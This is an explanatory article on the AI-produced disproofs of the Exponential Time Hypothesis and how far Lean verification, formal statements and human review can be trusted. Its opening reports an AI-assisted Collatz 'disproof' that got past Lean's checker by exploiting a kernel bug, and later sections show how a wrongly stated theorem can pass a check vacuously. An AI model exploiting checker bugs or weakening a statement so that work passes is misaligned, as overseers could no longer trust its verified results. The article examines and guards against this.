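A clean list does not help if the kernel itself has a bug. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a rule for halving and tripling numbers. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it because it exploited an error in how the kernel handled certain nested definitions. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit three days later to a short proof of "false", from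 which any statement can be proved. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report.

The standard precaution is to check a proof with several kernels written by different people, because they are unlikely to share a bug. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), describes a single command that does this, `lake check --paranoid`. It reruns the whole proof in a sandbox, using the official kernel and four others. Under close human supervision, Claude wrote one of those four, con-leche, and a proof that con-leche never accepts a contradiction. The official kernel checked that proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have a bug, so there is also a version of con-leche in a different programming language.

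De Moura announced these tools 11 days before Anthropic released its ETH proof, so nobody has to rely on the official kernel alone. A bug in Lean is also an unlikely explanation for the ETH result, because two labs produced separate Lean proofs and both would have to depend on one. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to.

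### Reading the formal statement

Once Lean has accepted the proof, the remaining risk is that it proves the wrong theorem. Buzzard illustrates this with two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They assert that $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \geq 3$. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so $a = b = c = 0$ is a counterexample.

That mistake makes the statement false, and Lean would therefore reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. Compare these two versions of the claim about 3-SAT:

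1. There is one machine that solves every formula within the time bound.
2. For every $n$, there is a machine that solves every formula on $n$ variables within the time bound.

The two versions differ only in the order of a few words, but the second is trivial. For a fixed $n$ there are finitely many different formulas, if we ignore repeated clauses, so one can build a machine that stores all the answers and looks up the right one. The machine would be gigantic, but nothing in the second version limits its size, and Lean would accept the proof.

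Buzzard thinks that for a theorem like the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of symmetry, a proof is the best evidence that the theorem has been stated correctly. This is presumably because a wrong definition in the list would probably have made the theorem false. The argument is much weaker for ETH, where a careless statement could easily be true for an uninteresting reason.

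Fortunately, the ETH statement should be far easier to read. The classification needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, and a recent Lean version of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines just to state it. 3-SAT needs little more than variables, clauses and a machine that counts its steps. Anthropic put its statement in a separate file and kept it short so that a person could check it. A reader should look for the following:

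- $n$ counts the variables, and the formula may have any number of clauses.
- The machine gives the right answer for every formula, including those with no solution.
- The same machine works for every $n$.
- The running time is subexponential in $n$, up to a factor polynomial in the length of the formula.

According to Novaknown, Totó Busnello has read both labs' formal statements by hand, but he did not compare them with the papers. This check is useful because a reader can notice a swapped quantifier or a missing case without opening the paper, but it does not establish that the Lean theorem has the bound stated in the paper.

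### Comparing it with the printed theorem

Mismatches between a paper and its Lean code are common. Of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October, 290 came with Lean code. Buzzard notes on the Xena Project blog that for about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper by OpenAI's model contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI published code alongside the papers but never claimed that it proved their main theorems. Artificial Wasteland found that thirteen statements on its pages went beyond what its 26 files proved, although six kernels had accepted every file.

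OpenAI's ETH proof has a milder version of this problem. The Lean proof gives the bound

$$2^{O(n(\log\log n)^2/\sqrt{\log n})},$$

which has one more factor of $\log\log n$ than the bound in the paper.

OpenAI discloses the difference in the document that accompanies the Lean files, and Computational Complexity mentioned it two days after the announcement. With the extra factor of $\log\log n$, $n$ must be much larger before the saving appears. The table gives the share of brute force's exponent that remains under each bound, with the hidden constants set to 1 and logarithms in base 2.

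| Variables $n$ | Paper's bound | Lean bound |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{65{,}536}$ | 0.06 | 1 |
| $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| $2^{16{,}777{,}216}$ | 0.006 | 0.14 |
| $2^{1{,}073{,}741{,}824}$ | 0.0009 | 0.03 |

With these constants, the Lean bound beats brute force only once $n$ passes $2^{65{,}536}$, compared with $2^{16}$ for the paper's bound. The Lean bound guarantees fewer than $2^{0.1n}$ steps from about $n = 2^{41{,}000{,}000}$ onwards. It still refutes ETH, because $\sqrt{\log n}$ eventually outgrows any fixed power of $\log\log n$, so the exponent divided by $n$ tends to zero. Readers have to rely on the printed proof only if they need the exact running time.

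Szeider, who knows the field well, checked OpenAI's formal statement the day after the announcement. He concluded that it correctly states the intended result, for a weaker but still subexponential bound. He did not judge the proof, whose steps Lean checks, but Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the intended result. Novaknown doesn't mention his note and writes as if Busnello were the only person who checked OpenAI's statement.

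Anthropic's Lean proof covers the main theorem of its paper, with the sharper bound. In that respect it is the stronger of the two Lean proofs, but people have checked it less. In the paper, Anthropic explains that AI models wrote the Lean proof and other instances of the same models reviewed it. The models also compared it with the printed proof. Anthropic warns in the README that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says", and adds in an appendix to the paper that, at the time of writing, it knew of no person who had checked this. On 28 November, Novaknown still could not name anyone who had. Novaknown may have missed a check, as it did with Szeider's note, but Anthropic's Lean statement has no published check comparable to his.

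The review by instances of the same model is weak evidence that the statement is right, because if one instance misunderstands what a Lean definition allows, another may well misunderstand it in the same way. But Novaknown's headline, that copies of the same AI checked the proof, makes the situation sound worse than it is. Lean's kernel checked the steps, and it checks them the same way whether a person or a model wrote them. The models' judgment matters only for the two comparisons, of the theorems and of the proofs.

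For some theorems, software can do part of the comparison. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, contains statements that experts have already read carefully. In its Fermat project, Anthropic used a program called a comparator to confirm that it had proved Mathlib's statement of the theorem. Torres writes that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified within a day that Alpöge's code proves Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. For ETH, Anthropic supplied both the statement and the proof, so a person has to read the statement.

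### The machine model

The most specialised part of that reading is checking the machine model. The theorem means little unless a computer could perform each counted step quickly.

Suppose that a careless definition allows whole numbers of any length, and that the machine can multiply two of them, or combine them bit by bit, in a single step. Squaring a number roughly doubles its length. After about $n$ squarings, the machine has a number with $2^n$ bits, which is enough to give every setting of the variables its own bit. With three variables there are eight settings, from 000 to 111, and each variable becomes an eight-bit number that has a 1 wherever the variable is true:

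| | Bits for the settings 000 to 111 |
|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 00001111 |
| $x_2$ | 00110011 |
| $x_3$ | 01010101 |
| $x_1$ or $x_2$ | 00111111 |
| $x_2$ or $x_3$ | 01110111 |
| not $x_1$ or not $x_2$ or not $x_3$ | 11111110 |
| All three clauses | 00110110 |

This is the three-clause formula from the beginning, and the four 1s in the last row mark its four solutions. The same method would work for any number of variables, so the machine would "solve" 3-SAT in polynomial time. An ordinary computer, which handles a fixed number of bits at a time, would take about $2^n$ steps to carry out the same method. Lean would accept the theorem about the machine, but that theorem would have no bearing on ETH.

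Both labs' ETH papers count steps on a model of an ordinary computer, while their Lean proofs count steps on a more theoretical machine. The textbook examples of these two kinds are the random-access machine, which can fetch any memory cell in one step, and the Turing machine, which has to move along a tape cell by cell. On 26 October, the day of the release, Toledo pointed out that the link between the machines used in the papers and in Lean was informal.

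On 6 November he reported checks that close this gap for both labs, along with a machine-checked running-time bound on the ordinary-computer model. According to Novaknown, *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reports that outside researchers closed the gap between 2 and 5 November, which may refer to the same work.

Toledo lists several limits to his work. Some steps of the link are still in prose. Claude agents wrote the link, and a reviewer agent approved the work on the supporting library, which he says "is not human approval". He also notes that agreement between the Lean definition of ETH and the textbook one "remains a reading, not a theorem". More Lean code would not change that, because someone would have to read the new code too.

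The steps in prose are the most substantial of these limits, but they are unlikely to hide a serious problem, because the usual machine models can all simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown. Suppose that $T$ steps on the machine in Lean take an ordinary computer as many as $T^3$ steps. A running time of $2^{0.01n}$ then becomes $2^{0.03n}$. Any fixed power of $T$ multiplies the exponent by a constant, so an exponent that shrinks to nothing as a share of $n$ still does so. The $O$ in Anthropic's bound absorbs the constant. To save ETH, the machine in Lean would have to be exponentially more powerful than a real computer, like the one with the giant numbers. A reader can check whether the definition ever lets one step handle an unlimited amount of data.

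### What the Lean work establishes

ETH is false, and the Lean proofs are the strongest evidence of that. Either proof would be enough. Szeider, a specialist, has read the formal statement in OpenAI's proof and found it correct, and Toledo has linked it to an ordinary computer. Anthropic's proof reaches the same conclusion with a sharper bound. ETH could be true only if both proofs failed, most plausibly because each lab had written a statement that was too weak. Szeider would also have had to miss that weakness in OpenAI's statement.

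Anyone who wants to rely on Anthropic's theorem separately, for instance for the exact running time, should do a little more work by building the snapshot, printing the axioms, and reading the short statement file alongside the paper's main theorem. Somebody who knows both Lean and complexity theory could probably do the reading in an afternoon, and the result would be worth publishing.

A lemma printed in Anthropic's paper may contain an error that the Lean proof avoids or repairs, and only AI models have compared the two versions. The theorem would still be true, but a researcher who took the lemma from the paper would copy the error. OpenAI has already retracted three of its October papers because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code. Anyone building on part of Claude's argument should therefore use the corresponding theorem from the Lean files.

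## How OpenAI's proof compares in argument and presentation

OpenAI's model found its disproof on 16 October, the same day Claude found its own, and Lean accepted a version of it on the 17th. OpenAI dated its manuscript 25 October and released it on the 26th. An OpenAI researcher's post on X, which Popular AI reproduces, was published at 9:36 p.m. UTC, about seven and a half hours before the time stamp on Anthropic's listing.

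### OpenAI's announcement

ETH was one of three results in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The mathematical one was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how long waves can stay sharply focused. The physics one was a rigorous construction of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. 张 (2026), in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*, gives the dates:

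| Result | Model's proof | Lean check | Release of the AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum chromodynamics | 9 and 18 September | 16 October | withheld |
| ETH | 16 October | 17 October | public |
| Local smoothing | 18 October | 19 October | public |

(The first physics date is for a part of the problem called Yang–Mills existence.)

OpenAI had changed how it releases such work. It had put its 722 manuscripts of 6 October online all at once and withdrawn three within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. For the 26 October results, it first asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and let them advise on the release. The physicists, whose group David Gross chairs according to the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics' *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, preferred to keep the AI's output private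 for now. For ETH, OpenAI recruited Ryan Williams of MIT, who brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi, and OpenAI published the material immediately.

OpenAI needed most of the time between discovery and release to make the proof readable. Novaknown relays an account in *Science* that the first version was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent ten days rewriting it, which is the whole interval from 16 to 26 October. Anthropic's researchers had the same ten days to improve their own presentation, so neither published paper shows how well a model writes without editing.

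The Lean check came at the start of this period, which may explain why OpenAI's Lean proof has a slightly weaker time bound than its paper. The sharper bound is in an appendix, which the model or the team could have added after 17 October.

### What the two theorems cover

Both algorithms are deterministic and count solutions within the same time bound. OpenAI states its theorem for $k$-SAT with any fixed $k \geq 2$, while Anthropic's title and abstract are about 3-SAT.

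Deciding 2-SAT takes only polynomial time, but counting its solutions is as hard as counting the solutions of 3-SAT, up to polynomial factors. A theorem about counting is therefore nontrivial even for $k = 2$.

An algorithm for 3-SAT is enough to bring down SETH, as the clause-splitting trick showed, but that trick gives a poor theorem for longer clauses. It needs a sparse formula to start with. Suppose sparsification leaves about $\varepsilon^{-a}$ clauses per variable, for some constant $a$ that depends on $k$. The split formula then has about $\varepsilon^{-a}n$ variables, and the share of brute force's exponent that remains is roughly

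$$\varepsilon + \varepsilon^{-a}\,\frac{\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}}.$$

The best choice of $\varepsilon$ makes the two terms equal, which gives a share of about $(\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})^{1/(a+1)}$. For $n = 2^{65{,}536}$ and $a = 3$, with the hidden constants set to 1, the share is 0.5 instead of 0.06.

Splitting a clause can also change the number of solutions. In the earlier example, a clause on $x_1$ to $x_5$ became three clauses with two new variables, $y_1$ and $y_2$. If only $x_1$ and $x_5$ are true, three of the four settings of $y_1$ and $y_2$ satisfy the new clauses, so one solution becomes three. Adding clauses that determine each $y$ from the other variables prevents this.

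OpenAI's and Anthropic's proofs avoid both problems by treating every $k$ directly. Anthropic's does this in Theorem D, which has $k$ as a parameter. For fixed $k$, the two bounds differ at most in the hidden constant, and the headline result in Anthropic's paper is narrower mainly by choice of emphasis.

Memory is a more substantial difference. OpenAI's algorithm uses only polynomial space, and Popular AI notes that the Lean proof includes a polynomial bound on the tape the machine uses. Anthropic makes no claim about memory in its abstract. If Claude's algorithm stores its merged tables in full, it needs more than polynomial space, since the number of entries in a table doubles with each shared bit. It could probably recompute entries as needed with little extra time, but this would need a separate proof.

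### OpenAI's route through polynomial equations

The available outline of OpenAI's argument is short. Hermes (2026), in *ETH Is Dead*, a blog post written by a language model, summarises the paper's own overview as a chain of three steps:

1. Find linear summaries of the satisfying settings that many clauses can share.
2. Use them to swap each clause for a "replacement form", a polynomial of low degree.
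3. Count the common zeros of the resulting sparse system of polynomial equations.

A small example shows what these terms mean and why such steps can help. In arithmetic modulo 2 the only numbers are 0 and 1, and $1 + 1 = 0$. If 1 stands for true, the clause ($x_1$ or $x_2$) fails exactly when $(1 + x_1)(1 + x_2)$ equals 1. The three-clause formula from the beginning therefore becomes three equations:

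$$(1+x_1)(1+x_2) = 0, \qquad (1+x_2)(1+x_3) = 0, \qquad x_1x_2x_3 = 0$$

The satisfying settings are the common zeros of the three polynomials, and there are four of them, as before. Two of the polynomials have degree 2 and one has degree 3. (The degree is the largest number of variables multiplied together.)

A linear summary is a sum of some of the variables modulo 2. For example, $u = x_1 + x_3$ is 0 if $x_1$ and $x_3$ are equal and 1 if they differ. We can try both values of $u$.

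If $u = 0$, then $x_3 = x_1$. The first two equations become identical and rule out the case where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both false. The last becomes $x_1x_2 = 0$, which rules out the case where both are true. Together they are equivalent to $x_1 + x_2 = 1$.

If $u = 1$, exactly one of $x_1$ and $x_3$ is false. The clause containing the false variable and $x_2$ then forces $x_2$ to be true. The last equation holds because $x_1$ and $x_3$ are never both true.

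| $u = x_1 + x_3$ | What replaces the three clauses | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ | 2 |
| 1 | $x_2 = 1$ | 2 |

A single summary, shared by all three clauses, turns equations of degree 2 and 3 into linear equations, whose solutions Gaussian elimination can count in polynomial time.

An algorithm that tries all the values of $s$ summaries has $2^s$ cases, so $s$ must be a vanishing share of $n$. So few summaries can't be expected to make every clause of a general formula linear. That would explain why OpenAI's replacement forms are low-degree rather than linear, and why the proof needs a third step to count their zeros.

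Low degree alone does not make that counting easy, because quadratic equations can express any 3-SAT formula. For example, a new variable $z$ with $z + x_1x_2 = 0$ turns $x_1x_2x_3 = 0$ into $zx_3 = 0$, and the number of solutions stays the same because $x_1$ and $x_2$ determine $z$. On sparse formulas this adds only $O(n)$ variables, so a subexponential method for all quadratic systems would refute ETH without replacement forms. OpenAI's system must have further structure that makes counting easier, presumably including its sparsity.

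Two of the reviewers, Paturi and Williams, know this kind of problem well. In 2017 they and Daniel Lokshtanov, Suguru Tamaki and Huacheng Yu published an algorithm that solves polynomial equations of any fixed degree over finite fields exponentially faster than brute force, though still in exponential time. OpenAI's proof thus ends with a kind of problem that specialists in satisfiability had already studied, whereas Claude's uses tensor networks, which fewer of them work with.

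### Whether the central idea is the same

Equations and tables can describe the same problem. Let $p_1, \dots, p_m$ be the polynomials for the $m$ clauses of a formula. The number of their common zeros is

$$\frac{1}{2^m}\sum_{x}\sum_{y} (-1)^{\,y_1p_1(x) + \cdots + y_mp_m(x)},$$

where $x$ runs over all settings of the variables and $y$ over all strings of $m$ bits. If $x$ satisfies every clause, each term of the inner sum is 1 and the total is $2^m$. If $x$ violates some clause $i$, flipping $y_i$ changes the sign, so the terms cancel in pairs. This is a sum over shared bits of a product of small tables with entries 1 and −1, which is a tensor network. Anyone could therefore restate OpenAI's counting problem in Claude's language. What matters for the comparison is the step that makes each algorithm faster than brute force.

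For Claude's algorithm, that step is rewriting the crossings as signed sums. The octonion version has a clear resemblance to OpenAI's outline. After a merge of rows, the two sides share only $a \oplus b$, a string made of sums modulo 2, so it is a linear summary of $a$ and $b$. The rest of the information is in the sign $\sigma(a,b)$, which is $(-1)^{f(a,b)}$ for a polynomial of degree 3:

$$f(a,b) = \sum_{i \leq j} a_ib_j + b_1a_2a_3 + a_1b_2a_3 + a_1a_2b_3$$

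Helena Albuquerque and Shahn Majid described the octonions in this way in 1999, and Anthropic cites their paper. The formula also gives a direct proof of the cancellation that Claude's algorithm needs. Row and Col have opposite signs if, for every nonzero string $k$,

$$f(a,k) + f(a \oplus k, k) = 1 \pmod 2.$$

When we multiply this out, every term that contains a bit of $a$ appears twice and vanishes. What remains is

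$$k_1 + k_2 + k_3 + k_1k_2 + k_1k_3 + k_2k_3 + k_1k_2k_3,$$

which is 1 unless all three bits of $k$ are 0. It is the polynomial for the clause ($k_1$ or $k_2$ or $k_3$).

Linear summaries and low-degree polynomials appear in both proofs. This suggests the arguments may be related, but both tools are so common in arithmetic modulo 2 that two unrelated arguments could easily use them. The partition pieces, which give Anthropic's final bound, also have no counterpart in the outline of OpenAI's proof.

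The identical bounds don't show that the two proofs share an idea, because a square root can arise in different ways. In Claude's algorithm it comes from a factor of about $1/\sqrt{2}$ per round, and it would be a strange coincidence if an unrelated recursion had exactly the same factor. But a square root can also come from a simple trade-off. If a method's bound is the sum of $\delta n$ and $n/(\delta\log n)$, where the designer chooses $\delta$, the best choice is $\delta = 1/\sqrt{\log n}$, and the total is $2n/\sqrt{\log n}$. OpenAI's bound could come from such a trade-off, with no counterpart to the octonions or partitions.

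The factor of $\log\log n$ is even weaker evidence. In Claude's algorithm it comes from the density after sparsification, and a quite different algorithm could get the same factor in the same way if it also has to specify one clause among those near a variable.

The central constructions look different. Claude's algorithm rewrites how tables share bits and then chooses an order in which to merge them, while OpenAI's reduces clauses to simpler equations and counts their zeros. The two may still share a deeper principle, and the place to look for it is in how OpenAI's replacement forms relate to Claude's octonion pieces. Translating one into the other would settle the question.

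Williams has said that both proofs contain a piece that seems "radically novel". He could mean one new idea that both models found or a different one in each proof. In Claude's proof, the most likely candidate is the rewriting of a network as a signed sum, with a separate merging order for every term, since nearly all the other ingredients were known. In OpenAI's proof, the natural guess is the replacement forms, because sparsification and polynomial equations are both familiar. Williams has worked for years on the links between satisfiability algorithms and lower bounds, so his opinion carries weight, but it is a first impression of two long papers, as he acknowledges by saying "seems".

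### How the papers are written

OpenAI's 67-page manuscript puts the algorithm with the sharper bound in an appendix, which presumably makes the main argument easier to follow. Anthropic's paper also has two constructions, but they share one recursion. A reader can learn that recursion with the octonion pieces, whose key identity fits on a few lines, and then substitute the partition pieces to get the better bound. This arrangement is probably more helpful to someone who wants to know why ETH fails, because the cancellation is simple enough to verify with a four-clause formula.

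Lance Fortnow, an experienced complexity theorist, suggested in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that Claude was perhaps worse at proving theorems than OpenAI's unreleased model but did a "better job writing them up". He was responding to complaints about OpenAI's October manuscripts, and he posted on 21 October, five days before either ETH paper was public. His comparison therefore applies to earlier papers and is not a review of these two.

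The *Science* account of the unreadable first version fits Fortnow's view of OpenAI's model. There is no similar account of Claude's first draft, so the comparison is one-sided. Testing his view properly would require comparing the models' unedited drafts. The other half of his remark was already out of date when he wrote it, because an internal Claude model had found its own disproof of ETH, though he was presumably thinking of the versions of Claude he could use.

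When Fortnow wrote about the ETH papers themselves, on 28 October, he recommended Ryan O'Donnell's simplified version over both of them for readers who wanted to understand the proof. This is only a mild criticism of the labs, since people's first proofs are often hard to follow too. In the post on messy proofs, Fortnow recalled that as a new graduate student in 1985 he checked every step of a handwritten manuscript by Johan Håstad. When he began presenting the details to his adviser, Michael Sipser, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition, and Fortnow "had nothing".

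With Lean, a reader of either ETH paper could be sure the theorem is true without knowing why. Both companies have conceded that more work on understanding is needed. OpenAI describes its manuscripts as "raw research data" that academics still have to turn into understanding. Anthropic's "some parts" label on Hexagon is more specific because it applies to this one paper.

### Practical limits and consequences

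Anthropic is much clearer than OpenAI about how little its algorithm helps in practice. Its figure of $10^{10{,}000}$ variables is easy to quote, and Voss (2026) lists it among the main points at the top of a short news article, *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*. OpenAI gives no such number for its algorithm. According to 张, it cautions more generally that turning the theory into practical gains would take much further research. A journalist could reasonably conclude from this that practical gains were the next step, and readers had to wait for Szeider's calculation to learn otherwise.

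OpenAI is careful on another point. According to Hermes, the manuscript makes clear that the result does not carry over to all of NP.

Hermes also mentions consequences of the result: subexponential algorithms for counting graph colourings and perfect matchings (ways of pairing up all the vertices of a graph along its edges), and a lower bound for circuits. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates for inputs of one length. The bound follows from a 2013 theorem of Williams, which shows that if ETH fails, some problems have no circuits whose size is proportional to the input length. A machine can solve these problems in time $2^{O(n)}$ if it can also get instant answers to questions in NP.

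A faster algorithm can be used to prove that something else is hard, usually by contradiction. If all those problems had small circuits, the circuits could be used to write short descriptions of very long computations. The faster satisfiability algorithm would then check these descriptions too quickly, contradicting a known theorem about how much more a machine can do with more time. Such lower bounds are rare because mathematicians have few ways to rule out every possible circuit. This one requires only that ETH is false, so it also follows from Anthropic's proof.

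### Credit, disclosure and outside experts

OpenAI's manuscript lists "OPENAI" as its only author, as Hexagon's record lists Anthropic. Hermes reports that OpenAI seeks no academic credit. It also reports that OpenAI has given $5 million to the Simons Foundation, which funds research in mathematics, for researchers who study AI-produced results. Giving up credit does not solve the problem of authorship, but OpenAI's reviewers can at least serve as a point of contact for its proof.

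The companies disclosed different things about the discovery. Anthropic gave a token count and said there was "no human input". 张's detailed account of OpenAI's announcement gives the dates of the proof and the Lean check, but no token count, prompt or number of failed attempts. But according to Hermes, OpenAI released all its raw data on the ETH result because the reviewers insisted. If the data include the first draft, outsiders can see what the model wrote before the team rewrote it, which is more useful than a token count for judging how much people contributed. Anthropic has published only the finished paper, its source and the Lean files.

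The largest difference in how the companies handled their proofs is that OpenAI contacted experts before the release. The experts were able to judge the result and had reason to be sceptical, since two of them had proposed ETH. But the early contact also gave them a head start. Hermes, relaying *The Verge*, writes that AGMAI, a mathematics advisory panel, had warned AI companies against this practice shortly before the announcement because it gives researchers unequal access and lets companies borrow the experts' reputations.

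Publishing the ETH material on the day of the announcement removed most of the unequal access. The concern about reputation is harder to dismiss, because a headline that mentions the inventors of ETH makes a proof look better tested than it is. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, wrote on the first evening that OpenAI had handed the work to "shepherds" to complete. Williams, Impagliazzo and Paturi evidently saw the risk and stated in their open letter that their involvement was not a certification.

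Anthropic appointed no outside reviewers, so it did not rely on anyone else's reputation, but this also meant that no specialist was ready to explain its paper when it came out. OpenAI's approach seems better for a result of this importance, provided that the material becomes public at the same time.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Model found the proof | 16 October | 16 October |
| Public release (UTC) | 26 October, 9:36 p.m. | 27 October, 5:12 a.m. |
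| Headline theorem | counting for k-SAT, every fixed $k \geq 2$ | counting for 3-SAT; Theorem D covers other $k$ |
| Exponent in the paper | $O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})$ | the same |
| Memory | polynomial | no claim in the abstract |
| Main objects | polynomial equations | tables that share bits |
| Central step | linear summaries and low-degree replacement forms | signed sums of networks, each with its own merging order |
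| Stated practical limit | no input size given | no gain below $10^{10{,}000}$ variables for $m = 5n$ |
| Listed author | OPENAI | Anthropic |
| Account of the discovery | dates and raw data | date, token count and "no human input" |
| Outside experts before release | Williams, Impagliazzo and Paturi | none appointed |

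## How other researchers simplified and reviewed the proofs

Less than two days after OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler refutation of ETH. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had posted another by 28 November. The three academics OpenAI asked to examine its proof opened a public discussion on 26 October and have proposed a meeting, but they had not reached a verdict a month later. For now, the shorter proofs are better evidence than the official review that people understand why ETH fails.

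### Three shorter proofs

O'Donnell, a complexity theorist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote a paper explaining the result. Kintali, also a computer scientist, posted his own version at about the same time. Lance Fortnow linked to both on Computational Complexity and approved of their "focusing on simplicity rather than getting the best bounds". He gave no running time for either and did not mention whether AI helped. The exact bound matters little for disproving ETH, which fails if the exponent drops below every fixed fraction of $n$.

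Readers lost track of the bounds. Sixteen minutes after Fortnow published his post, which gave a saving of $\sqrt{\log n}$, an anonymous commenter remembered seeing $\log n$ and $(\log n)^{3/2}$ elsewhere and wondered whether simpler versions of the proof explained the difference. That is unlikely, because simplifying a proof usually makes the saving smaller, and both of these are larger. The two labs' papers agree on a saving of $\sqrt{\log n}$, reduced by a factor of $\log\log n$.

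Mazor and Pass, who both work in cryptography, describe their paper as an "alternative elementary and self-contained proof". It is 18 pages long, about a quarter of the length of OpenAI's manuscript. An "elementary" proof uses only basic tools, though it can still be hard to follow. A "self-contained" proof does not require readers to look up theorems elsewhere, which is convenient here because Anthropic's paper has 92 references.

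They used OpenAI's ChatGPT (Astra) heavily. According to the statement Cook quotes, they used it to learn about the problem, explore possible constructions, formalize their sketches and help with the writing. They credit themselves with "the main ideas underlying the constructions and abstractions". This nearly reverses the division of labour at Anthropic, where Claude found the algorithm and people improved the presentation.

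Mathematicians have treated other AI proofs in the same way. In early October, OpenAI released a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros of certain functions that number theorists use to study the primes, do not exist. Within weeks, several people had posted ever simpler versions, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI. Ben Green of Oxford produced his version through conversations with Astra and wrote that "no human originality is claimed". Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, then shortened the proof to three pages.

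Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who helped simplify that proof, said, "I generally won't read AI papers directly." He asks an AI model for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and goes back with questions when he gets stuck. If people approach the ETH proofs the same way, many could understand the argument while hardly anyone reads the original papers.

### What a refutation can do without

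Claude's algorithm has several separate parts, so we can work out which ones a shorter proof could omit. It could omit a part if the exponent per shared bit, $e$, still tends to zero without that part.

| Change to Claude's algorithm | What happens to $e$ | Does it still refute ETH? |
|---|---|---|
| Use octonion pieces instead of partitions | tends to 0, but more slowly | yes |
| Leave out Theorem D and sparsify with a fixed $\varepsilon$ | tends to 0 | yes |
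| Merge tables without rewriting the crossings | stays at 0.44 or more | no |
| Evaluate every octonion term separately | stays at 0.67 or more | no |
| Leave out the regrouping after a merge | stops at about 0.71, after one round | no |

Much of the paper's difficulty comes from the partitions and Theorem D, which only improve the bound. The refutation itself depends on rewriting crossings as signed sums without creating a large number of terms to evaluate separately, and on regrouping the merged tables so that the algorithm can repeat the process. Any shorter version of Claude's argument has to keep both steps in some form. Mazor and Pass call their proof an alternative, so it may avoid them.

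A shorter proof can also fix the number of rounds in advance. ETH claims that some constant $c$ above 0 is a lower limit for every algorithm, so it is enough to have, for each $c$, an algorithm that gets below it. Take formulas with five clauses per variable, which give $14n$ shared bits. If each round multiplies $e$ by $\rho$ and we ignore the small overheads, $\ell$ rounds are enough when

$$14\,\rho^{\ell} < c.$$

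With $\rho = 1/\sqrt{2}$ for the partitions and $11/12$ for the octonions, this gives the following numbers of rounds:

| Target running time | Rounds with partitions | Rounds with octonions |
|---|---|---|
| $2^n$ (brute force) | 8 | 31 |
| $2^{0.386n}$ (PPSZ) | 11 | 42 |
| $2^{0.1n}$ | 15 | 57 |
| $2^{0.01n}$ | 21 | 84 |

(Anthropic's own parameters take nine rounds to match brute force, because regrouping has a price that this calculation leaves out.)

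For any fixed $c$, the numbers of rounds and tables are constant, which allows another simplification. Anthropic's paper uses a probability argument to show that a balanced grouping exists, and a deterministic algorithm then has to find one. With a constant number of tables, the algorithm can try every grouping in time that doesn't depend on $n$.

All this makes the crossover size much larger. Each round at least squares the number of tables. Starting from Anthropic's $2^{18}$ tables, eight rounds give a number with about 1,400 digits, and 31 rounds give one with more than 11 billion digits. The formula has to be even larger to supply that many tables. This makes no difference for ETH, because both crossover sizes are finite.

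OpenAI made a similar trade-off within its own paper. The main text contains a complete refutation without the appendix, but its bound is worse and its algorithm, as Szeider calculated, remains an exhaustive search up to far larger sizes.

### The review by Williams, Impagliazzo and Paturi

OpenAI recruited Ryan Williams, who brought in Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi. Novaknown, citing *Science*, reports that they took no payment and signed no secrecy agreement. The lack of a secrecy agreement matters more to readers of their conclusions, because the reviewers can publicly report any error as soon as they find it. A secrecy agreement might have let OpenAI delay or block a negative finding.

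They introduced themselves to the field in an open letter, the *Message to the TCS Community on ETH* (TCS stands for theoretical computer science). They explained that OpenAI had told them of a "claimed refutation" and planned to release the documents, and that their names might appear with the release. They invited their colleagues to join the examination, which they opened on their discussion site with the sentence "Our involvement should not be taken as certification of the claim".

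Anyone can contribute to the review, and nobody is assigned to announce a decision, whereas a journal editor decides after getting confidential reports from a few people. This open process has already produced useful work, since the site has a page, dated 30 October, for outsiders' checks of the Lean files. But volunteers can discuss the proof for a long time without anyone taking responsibility for reading all of it.

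The review was unfinished when Popular AI described it on 27 October, and a 7 November article was headlined *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict*. On 28 November, Novaknown reported that the reviewers had issued no report and set no date for one. They had proposed a virtual meeting before the end of 2026 and were asking the community what form it should take. A conference could follow, possibly in person in 2027.

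Referees often take many months to review a long paper in this field, and these three are unpaid and have no deadline, so a month without a verdict is not a sign of trouble. If they had found a serious gap in the first weeks, they would have had good reason to announce it, and no agreement with OpenAI would have stopped them.

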